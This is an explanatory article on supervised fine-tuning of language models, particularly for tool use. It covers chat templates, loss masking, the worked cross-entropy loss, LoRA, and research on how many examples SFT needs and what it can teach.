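# Supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of post-training, and how many examples tool use needs

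## From a text predictor to an assistant that calls tools

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and operates other software. It is usually the first stage of training after the initial training on web text. Published advice on how many pairs it takes differs by a factor of about 20,000. OpenAI's guide to SFT suggests that a customer with one particular use in mind start with 50, while Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the number for a general-purpose assistant at around a million. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the examples have to teach, which depends on what the model can do before SFT.

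### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining runs the model through a very large body of text and adjusts it at each point to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Barolo's introduction for researchers, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens. In Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection that Ai2 published in full, about 85% of the text comes from a general crawl of the web. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. To generate text with it, a program starts from a supplied opening, then repeatedly picks a next token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the end.

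A base model continues a question as it would any other text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce the same question about Germany and then Italy, as Lambert points out. This doesn't help the person asking, but it is a reasonable prediction, because many pages containing that question are quizzes, where the next line is another question.

Lambert also shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, and eventually describes what kind of calendar year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model could already produce the fact, and the further training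 made the model present it as an answer and then stop.

Base models now often see instruction-like data before SFT. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a small base model from 2023, could follow rudimentary instructions without any instruction training, which *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) tentatively attributed to the exercises with answers in its synthetic training text. Developers now often include such material on purpose, in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found a growing number of mainstream models with instruction data in that phase, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, that were midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-related material. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, counts midtraining as part of pretraining,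 so a midtrained model is still called a base model. This complicates any count of how many examples SFT needs, because a few hundred may look remarkably effective if the base model was already trained on thousands of records of software agents at work.

### The stages of post-training

*Post-training* is all the training done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps). Its three main methods usually come in the order below.

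SFT shows the model an input together with a finished output and trains it to reproduce that output, token by token. The output may come from a person or from a *teacher model*, a stronger model whose outputs serve as training examples. OpenAI's guide describes refining the instructions to a large teacher model until its results are good, keeping the responses that meet the criteria, and training a smaller model on them. OpenAI is now winding down the platform on which its customers did this. For tool use, most training sets now rely on model-generated data because, as Lambert notes, records written by people are expensive to collect.

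Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same input, with one marked as better. It moves the model towards the better response and away from the worse one, so the model gets examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not provide.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and a reward determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each one. The reward can come from a check with a definite outcome, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. For an agent, the reward can depend on whether it completed the task.

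The last two overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference tuning, developers first train a separate model to predict which response people will prefer, then run RL with its scores as the reward. The order can also vary. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went back to SFT after a long round of RL and then ran RL again. But nearly every recipe Lambert describes has SFT at or near the start.

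Fine-tuning is older than this arrangement. When OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in June 2018, it pretrained the model once on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it for one task at a time, such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another or picking the right ending for a story. Researchers then began to write every task as text in and text out, so they could combine many datasets in one training run. Lambert traces *instruction tuning*, which is SFT on a large and varied collection of written instructions, to this change. He names FLAN, a Google project of 2021, among the prominent examples. Another is T0, the model of *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Its templates present the same question after "Combine facts and answer this", after "Formulate an answer to this elaborate question", and as the first question of a final exam. Researchers hoped that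 a model trained on enough tasks in enough wordings would follow instructions for tasks outside its training set, and this largely happened. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made SFT on instructions the first of three stages.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model outputs text, so it cannot look up today's weather or move a file by itself. With tool use, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and software outside the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide illustrates the whole exchange with a simple weather lookup.

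It starts with a *tool schema*, the description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments that the developer places in the model's input. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one place",
  "arguments": {
    "location": "text, city and country",
    "units": "either celsius or fahrenheit"
  },
  "required": ["location", "units"]
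}
```

Now a user asks what the weather is like in Paris today. Instead of a reply, the model writes a *tool call*, structured text that names a function and its arguments for outside software to execute:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

At this point nobody has looked anything up. The developer's application reads the call, runs its own weather code and gets back a result:

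```
{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}
```

The application then sends the model the schema, the question, the call and the result. The model responds with an ordinary sentence telling the user that it is 25°C in Paris. If the task had required more information, the model could have written another call, and the application would have repeated the process until the model produced an output without a call. The full record of one task, with its user messages, model turns, tool calls and tool results, is a *trajectory*. This one contains a single call, but the trajectory of an agent repairing a program can run to many thousands of tokens.

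There are four places in this small exchange where the model can go wrong.

One decision is whether to call a tool at all. If the user had asked why it rains, a lookup would have been pointless, and if they had asked about the weather without naming a place, the model should have asked which place they meant. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point to When2Call, a benchmark built around the choice between calling a tool, asking a question and doing without. They also report that needless calls can make overall performance worse even when the tool works.

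Choosing which tool to call is trivial with one schema and harder with fifty. OpenAI advises developers to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

The model also has to fill in the arguments. The user said only "Paris", but the schema requires a country and a unit, so the model supplied France from general knowledge and guessed that people in Paris use Celsius. Software can help with the format of the arguments. Under constrained decoding, which Lambert describes as common in production systems, the program that runs the model rules out tokens that would break the required format, so the call is always valid JSON (the notation in the blocks above) with arguments of the right type. The values can still be wrong, since "Paris, Texas" would also be accepted.

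Finally, the model has to decide whether to use the result in its answer, use it in the arguments of the next call, or try a different approach because the result is an error message.

A training set can cover some of these and miss others entirely. OpenAI's guide to SFT gives ten sample records, each with a schema, a user's question and the desired tool call. In all ten, the user asks about the weather in an American city, and the record ends with a call to the same function in Celsius. The records only illustrate the file format, but ten thousand like them would contain no case in which calling a tool would be wrong and no tool result for the model to read, however many cities they covered.

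### What the tests measure

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual benchmark for these skills. A typical test gives the model a request and one or more function descriptions, then scores the call it returns. Running thousands of real functions would be slow and unreliable, so for most tests the scoring program inspects the call without running it. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, argument names and values, and compares this with a reference answer and the function's definition. In the weather example, a call with the units before the location would pass, because the order of arguments doesn't matter. A call to the wrong function would fail, as would one with a number where the definition requires text. Some tests offer only functions irrelevant to the request, and the model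 passes these by not calling any.

The benchmark has grown in stages, so a score means little without the version and the part it comes from. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains two labels common in results: experts wrote the "Non-Live" tests for the first version, and users contributed the "Live" tests, which the second version added and which include more ambiguous requests. The third version added multi-turn conversations. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 tests in it, 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn. For the multi-turn tests, the scoring program does execute the calls, against a simulated system, and checks at the end of each turn whether that system is in the right state. Version 4 adds web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page.

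A low score can also result from a bad parser. Models write their calls in different formats, and a parser has to recognise the format before the call can be graded. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran into this problem with Velvet, a family of models reportedly trained by their developers for tool calling, because the evaluators could find no details of the call format.

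Tests of task completion instead measure whether the agent finished the job. In SWE-bench, the agent has to fix a real reported problem in a software project, given the report and the project's code. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a user while following a company's rules, and the score depends on the state of a database at the end. Neither test needs a reference answer for each call. An agent can still pass if it takes a roundabout path or corrects a mistake along the way, and it can fail after a long series of flawless calls because it misread one result. Hu and colleagues therefore classify BFCL separately, as a test of whether individual calls are correct, though this fits its single-turn tests much better than its newer ones.

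A model can score well on single calls but much worse on whole tasks. Suppose it gets each call right 95% of the time, a task needs ten calls, errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. It then completes 0.95^10 of its tasks, or about 60%. Real agents recover from some errors, so this estimate is too low. Patil and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. The best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long sequences of decisions.

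τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, which is how often an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it succeeds in all four of four attempts only about 41% of the time.

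## How a training example changes the model

To train a model on the weather exchange above, a developer stores it as a record containing the schema, the question about Paris, the tool call, the result and the closing sentence. A program converts the record into one sequence of tokens and looks up the probability the model gives each token that the model should have written. The program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise those probabilities.

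### From a record to a token sequence

A language model receives the user's messages, the tools' output and its own earlier replies as a single stream of text, so the boundaries between them have to be marked in the text itself. A *chat template* is the fixed pattern for marking them. In the weather record, the system part comes first, with an opening marker, the schema, any instructions from the developer and a closing marker. The user's question, the call, the result and the final sentence follow in that order, each between an opening and a closing marker. When the finished model is in use, the application applies the same template up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

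Developers choose different templates. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an Nvidia model. Its system part lists the tools between a pair of tags, and the model writes its call between another pair, with each argument in its own tags. Training on this format gives a model no practice in writing the JSON calls shown earlier, although the two formats carry the same information.

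Small differences between training and use can lower a model's score. In the SFT conversations that Yang and colleagues built for customer-service tasks, the model sees only the reasoning it has written since the user's latest message. The official code for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, removes all earlier reasoning, and the model scored 3 to 5 points lower under that rule. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch with training, but it may instead have come from losing useful reasoning. Keeping all of the reasoning also departs from the SFT data, yet it gave about the same accuracy as the rule used in training.

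Mixing several formats in one training set also seems to do harm. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, combined tool-use data from several sources for a family of open models from Ai2, and found that a single format was crucial to stable, high-quality tool use. They describe every tool in one standard notation, write every call as Python-like code between tags, and give tool results a separate role. They also added the tags to the model's vocabulary as special tokens, which worked better in preliminary experiments than tags in plain text. A plain-text tag splits into several tokens that also occur elsewhere, but with a special token the model opens a call by producing a single token that has no other use. They give no figures for either finding, so both are best read as practical experience from building a working model.

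### What the model is trained to write

Much of a tool-use trajectory comes from someone or something other than the model. The *loss mask* marks each token with a 1 if training should make the model more likely to write it, and with a 0 if the model should only read it. For the weather record, the usual mask looks like this:

| Part of the sequence | Where it comes from | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and instructions | The developer | 0 |
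| Question about Paris | The user | 0 |
| Tool call | The model | 1 |
| Temperature in Paris | The developer's weather code | 0 |
| Closing sentence | The model | 1 |

Any reasoning the model writes before the call also gets a 1, as does the marker that ends the call. A model that isn't trained on that marker may not stop and wait for the result.

The model still sees tokens marked 0 in the loss mask. It has to read the temperature to report it, so the result stays in the sequence and influences every later prediction. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which covers training for agents that solve physics problems, distinguishes the loss mask from the *attention mask*, which controls which tokens the model can see. Using the attention mask in place of the loss mask would hide the result and train the model to report temperatures it had never read.

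### The loss, worked by hand

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the tokens it should write. Each of these tokens contributes the negative natural logarithm of its probability. This is close to 0 if the model was almost certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. SFT minimises the average:

```
loss = −(m₁ ln p₁ + m₂ ln p₂ + … + m_T ln p_T) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T)
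```

Here p_t is the probability of the token at position t, given everything before it, and m_t is its mask. This quantity is the average negative log-likelihood of the kept tokens, or *cross-entropy*.

To keep the sums short, suppose the whole call is only four tokens long, and the model gives them these probabilities before training:

| Token to write | Probability p | −ln p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
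| Marker that opens a call | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Function name | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| "celsius" | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 |

The third column adds up to 2.408, so the average loss is about 0.60. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09, so the model would produce exactly this call about 9% of the time.

The token "celsius" has the largest effect on the weights. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, the last column of the table, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The push on "celsius" is therefore seven and a half times the push on the function name. If the model had given "fahrenheit" a probability of 0.70, that word would take most of the downward push. An algorithm called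 backpropagation then calculates how each weight contributed to the scores and in which direction to change it. How far a weight moves also depends on the rest of the network, but tokens the model already predicts well generally change the weights little.

The user never said which unit they wanted, so this example changes the model most on a choice the request left open. One such record does little harm, but if every record uses Celsius, as in OpenAI's samples, the model learns to default to Celsius. Mistakes in the data do more harm, because a competent model gives a wrong token a very low probability, and training on that token produces close to the largest possible update.

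The loss also penalizes every alternative to the recorded call, even one that would have worked just as well. *PACT* (2026), a method that combines SFT with reinforcement learning for tool-using agents, tries to reduce this problem. It always trains on complete calls, so that the model learns valid names and arguments, but gradually lowers their weight in the loss. It trains on only the opening portion of the reasoning before a call, and shortens that portion over time.

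### Why tool results get a zero

The same arithmetic explains the zero for the weather result. If the model gave the token "25" a probability of 0.02, that token would add 3.9 to the sum, more than all four tokens of the call together. Nothing in the question could help the model predict it, so training could only teach the model what temperatures are usual in Paris. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning and the training around it, warns that the model may learn to invent tool results instead of waiting for them.

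*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a two-billion-parameter model from Tencent, compared training with and without masks. Before training on trajectories of web research, the model averaged 26.2 on a set of research-related tests. It averaged 27.5 after training on every token in the trajectories, and 29.6 when a mask removed tool results, system text and user queries. Without a mask, the planning score fell from 35.7 to 33.7, although the model got better at carrying out actions.

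Masking mattered less for other material. It added only 0.4 points on average with general tool-use trajectories and made a marginal difference with code. *Youtu-LLM* suggests that predicting non-assistant text can teach a model something about how code behaves. This seems plausible, because a program's output often follows from its source, whereas a page of search results is unpredictable. The developers masked this text anyway to keep their method consistent across all their data.

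These experiments took place during midtraining, not SFT, and most of the tests were multiple-choice questions or short completions. The tests didn't measure how often the model invented a result. So masking seems to be a sensible default whose benefit depends on how predictable the results are.

### Learning from perfect prefixes

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding text, which is called *teacher forcing*. Even if the model would have written "fahrenheit" in a tool call, it predicts the rest of the call from the recorded "celsius", and the recorded result that follows is in Celsius. Because the whole sequence exists beforehand, the computer can evaluate every position in parallel, and training doesn't need working tools. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to analyse images by writing code, uses tool outputs stored when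 the data was made and runs no tools during SFT.

The drawback is that when the model acts alone, its input includes its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If it requests the weather for Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France, it gets back a plausible temperature, and successful training trajectories may contain nothing like this situation. One error can therefore make the next more likely, unlike in the earlier calculation for ten calls, where errors were independent.

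In the worst case, a model gets every step wrong after its first mistake. If it has a 1% chance of making that first mistake at each step, a 100-step task will contain about 37 wrong steps on average, compared with one if errors were independent. For a ten-step task, the averages are about 0.5 and 0.1. As long as errors are rare, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, though a model that can recover from a mistake does better than this.

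One remedy is to include mistakes in the data without training on them. *FaithEyes* (2026), another project on models that inspect images with code, uses trajectories in which a deliberately wrong first call precedes a correct one. The mask covers the first call, so the model reads the mistake and its result but learns to write only what comes after. The developers did this to keep the model from learning to fail first and succeed later. Training on the later steps should also give the model some practice in continuing after a mistake.

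### Packing and truncation

Tool-use trajectories vary widely in length. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports training on 30,395 of them, with a median length of 9,284 tokens and a maximum of 1,259,991. Training hardware works best on sequences of equal length. Padding the short ones with meaningless tokens wastes computation, so developers usually use *packing* instead, placing several examples end to end in one long sequence. Yuan and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per sequence, enough for three trajectories of median length. With packing, the attention mask normally also stops tokens in one example from attending to tokens in another.

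An example longer than the limit loses part of its text, which is called *truncation*. This affected 957 trajectories in *Davinci-Tool*, or 3.15%. If the software cuts at the end, as is common, the last few steps and the final answer are lost, and the longest trajectory would keep less than 3% of its tokens. The share of affected examples is small, but they are the longest, so they are likely to include the kind of work agents find hardest.

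Larger projects avoid much of this by using longer sequences. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), about a small experimental model, reports packed sequences of 262,144 tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about one of Nvidia's large models, reports 294,912. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), about a smaller model in the same family, describes a second stage of SFT with sequences of about 512,000 tokens.

### How much a long example counts

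The model changes its weights once per *batch*, a group of examples whose losses the software combines. How it combines them determines how much each example matters. Take a batch with a single tool call of 20 kept tokens and a long trajectory with 2,000. If every token counts equally, the short example has about 1% of the influence. If every example counts equally, it has 50%, and each of its tokens counts a hundred times as much as a token in the trajectory. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for text and images, gives a formula that covers both rules and a compromise between them:

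```
weight of an example ∝ nᵅ, with α = 1, ½ or 0
```

Here n is the number of kept tokens. An α of 1 weights all tokens equally, and an α of 0 weights all examples equally. At ½, the short example gets about 9% of the weight. The developers average by token for shorter contexts and use the square root in their 256,000-token stage, so that a few enormous examples don't dominate.

Neither averaging by example nor averaging by token is clearly right. *LongWriter* (2024), a project to make models write very long texts, found that averaging by example worsened results on tasks with long outputs, and switched to averaging by token. *Nemotron 3 Super* averaged by token in the first stage, then by conversation in the second to reduce the dominance of long outputs.

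The rule can also change by accident. When a batch doesn't fit into memory, the software processes it in pieces. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on an earlier set of models, describes how a widely used software library averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the pieces. With one example per piece, this silently gave equal weight to examples instead of tokens. The team fixed this by adding up the losses instead of averaging them.

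Under averaging by token, one of the long trajectories has as much influence as a hundred of the short calls. Two training sets with the same number of examples can therefore give tool use very different amounts of influence.

### Learning rate and epochs

The *learning rate* sets the size of each change. With AdamW, the most common algorithm for these updates, a weight typically moves by roughly the learning rate or less each time. At a rate of 0.00001, moving a weight by 0.01 would take about a thousand updates in the same direction. Most recipes start with the rate at or near its maximum and then lower it, so the last batches change the weights only slightly.

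| Source | Longest sequence, in tokens | Highest learning rate | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | about 256,000 | 0.00005 | falls to 0.000005 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, first stage | 294,912 | 0.000015 | falls to 0.000001 |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | 262,144 | 0.00001 | stays constant |
| Yuan and colleagues | 32,768 | 0.00001 | falls gradually |

The pretraining learning rate in *Youtu-LLM* peaked at 0.0004, eight to forty times these values. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models differ, but developers generally want SFT to redirect a base model without overwriting much of what it learned in pretraining.

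Batch sizes differ even more. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 33 million tokens per batch, with an initial learning rate of 0.00003, while Ettinger and colleagues used one million for their smaller models. In a batch of 33 million tokens, a 40-token tool call is about a millionth of the text. One such example has almost no effect, so the model picks up a habit only if many examples change its weights in the same direction.

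An *epoch* is one complete pass through the training data. Yang and colleagues got their best results after about one and a half epochs on millions of examples, and Ettinger and colleagues used two. Yuan and colleagues went through their 30,395 trajectories four times. *FaithEyes* used 457,000 examples for three epochs with one model and five with another. Repeating a small dataset increases its effect but adds no new situations, and with enough passes the model may start to memorise the wording of its examples.

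### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model. It needs far more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store each weight, the direction of its next change, and a running history of its past changes. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. That is more than many AI processors can hold, even before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

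*LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

```
W_new = W + s · B · A
```

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The number 16 is the *rank*, which the developer chooses, and s is a fixed scaling factor. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

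The loss, the mask and the teacher forcing stay the same. Backpropagation still runs through the whole network, but only A and B change and need the extra storage. The fixed weights of the seven-billion-weight model take about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. After training, a developer can permanently add the product of A and B to W, and the model then runs as fast as it did before. Alternatively, the developer can store A and B in a small separate file and load a different file for each task.

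LoRA saves memory by restricting the kinds of change it can make. Every row of the product is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, whereas full fine-tuning can change each row of W independently. This may limit both what the model learns and what it forgets. LoRA also usually leaves the model's table of token representations unchanged, and a newly added special token has no useful entry there yet. A developer who adopts the tool format from *Olmo 3* therefore has to train the entries for its new tokens as well, or the representation of the marker that opens a tool call will remain nearly useless.

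## What supervised fine-tuning teaches and what it does not

Raising the probability of a recorded answer may teach the model to do something it couldn't do before, or make it more likely to do something it already could. A developer may need only a few hundred examples to bring out an existing ability, but teaching a new one may take many thousands, or a better base model.

### A thousand examples

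*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known argument that SFT mostly brings out existing abilities, called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

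To test this, they collected exactly 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and they wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early base model from Meta, for 15 epochs and picked a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs. They used no preference tuning or RL.

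Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its responses, but training on more varied prompts and better answers did.

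LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, and the new model failed on only 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model how conversations work, so most of this ability must have been in the base model.

Others have since stated the idea more strongly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after SFT on only 1,000 examples. It attributes this result to a reasoning ability already present in the pretrained weights, and concludes that post-training cannot elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. The LIMI project makes a similar case for agents.

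### What a few examples reliably change

SFT quickly teaches a model the outward form of a response. The model learns to answer a question instead of following it with more questions, to use the expected layout, tone and length, and to stop at the end. LIMA added a new end-of-turn token so that it would carry no meaning from pretraining, and the model learned to use it from 1,000 examples. Research summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that SFT mainly changes the probabilities of tokens that carry style.

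Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how quickly a model learns a format. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and separately on questions that require finding one fact to look for another. Each answer had to follow a fixed layout of sub-questions, partial answers and a final result. GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors dropped within the first 100 examples and changed little afterwards. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to 7,500 maths problems and 2,700 fact-finding questions.

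### Skill that keeps rising

Across maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

```
P ∝ D^(1/b)
```

The constant b depends on the model and the task. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^(1/b). Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this growth must eventually slow, but the formula fit the results for training sets of up to about 10,000 examples.

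They also gave the same base model either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself, and asked GPT-4o which model's answers were better:

| | After LIMA examples | After task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Maths, judged better | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, judged better | 20% | 57% |

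In maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. The judge used the prompt from *LIMA*, so this casts doubt on preference results as evidence that 1,000 examples are enough. That many may make a model's answers pleasant but be far too few to make them correct.

Does a skill that keeps improving refute the hypothesis? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think not, because the original version never said how good a performance should come cheaply. They replace "superficial" with a measurable quantity:

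```
C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ
              on task T, given a model with weights θ
```

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a LoRA-style addition to the weights. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model makes the minimum program length very small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute this minimum, so the shortest program found gives only an upper limit on it.

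Some of these limits are very low. None of the pretrained models tested scored above 30% on GSM8K unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the base model must already have had most of the skill. With 151 kilobytes the same model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A model can therefore reach a good score with little added information, even when the last few points require a great deal of data.

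Another of their results fits the hypothesis less well. With the best program they found, the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, scored 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. If post-training had only made existing skill easier to reach, some program should have brought the pretrained version to about the same score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues may not have found that program. The post-training data also included the GSM8K training problems, and post-training covers more than SFT. Still, the 24-point gap suggests that post-training added something.

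### Facts the model did not know

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills, because researchers can check beforehand whether a model knows a fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

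The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. It did best on new questions after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs it had learned everything in the training set, and its answers to other questions had become worse. A simple formula captures most of the pattern:

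```
accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u
```

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set consists of unknown facts and the model learns them all, it loses about 4 points. In the most extreme case, when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, the model's accuracy on the kind of facts it had known best was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

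Few developers train for 50 epochs, but fine-tuning can do harm after just one. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five LLaMA models for a single epoch on questions sorted by how well each model already knew the answers. The models did best with 240 examples, and with 1,920 they did up to 14% worse. Results also depended on which facts were used: after 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% when trained on facts it had previously got right a quarter to half of the time, but 45.5% when trained on facts it had never got right.

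Gekhman and colleagues likewise got their best results by training on facts the model could recall only unreliably. They take this as evidence that SFT teaches more than style, because all their training sets had the same format but some left the model much better at using the knowledge it already had.

To locate the damage inside the model, Ye and colleagues took facts the base model knew well and compared the probabilities of the first answer token before and after SFT. The difference shrank as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then widened with larger sets as accuracy fell. They also compared the weights and found that fewer than 1% of them accounted for over 70% of the total change. Restoring the most-changed 20% of weights to their original values undid over 90% of the total change, yet it raised the accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts from 45.0% to 54.8%. Restoring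 60% left it with almost no correct answers. Most of the change, measured by size, was therefore useless or harmful for recalling facts, but some of the small changes were essential, perhaps because they encoded the answer format.

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that learning one fact can damage another because the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested the habit explanation with invented facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). A million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, but facts about made-up places with realistic names caused more errors as their number grew. A general habit of guessing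 should have done damage in both cases, so interference between similar names looks like the main cause, at least for short factual questions.

They also showed that a model can learn a format without the facts that come with it. Ordinary SFT on a mixture of known and unknown facts left a small Qwen model with 78% accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set. They also tried updating only the *attention layers*, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. The model then answered 95% of the known training questions in the right form, learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the familiar facts outside the set.

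SFT can therefore add facts. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for departing from its own earlier predictions, it learned the new facts almost as well as before and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. This contradicts the strongest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but not the weaker claim that *almost* all knowledge comes from pretraining.

### Copying a stronger model

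In 2023, many developers hoped to overcome the limits of their base models by training them on the output of a better model. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

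Much of that success came from matching ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The models' knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of this drop may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can miss it. But the models made no progress on coding or general problem solving either, and using a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations.

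Narrow imitation worked better. After SFT on about 6,000 trivia questions that ChatGPT wrote and answered, the same model scored 27. Given what Gekhman and colleagues found, most of that gain probably came from better use of facts the base model already had. Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning in general as a way to teach a model to extract its own knowledge.

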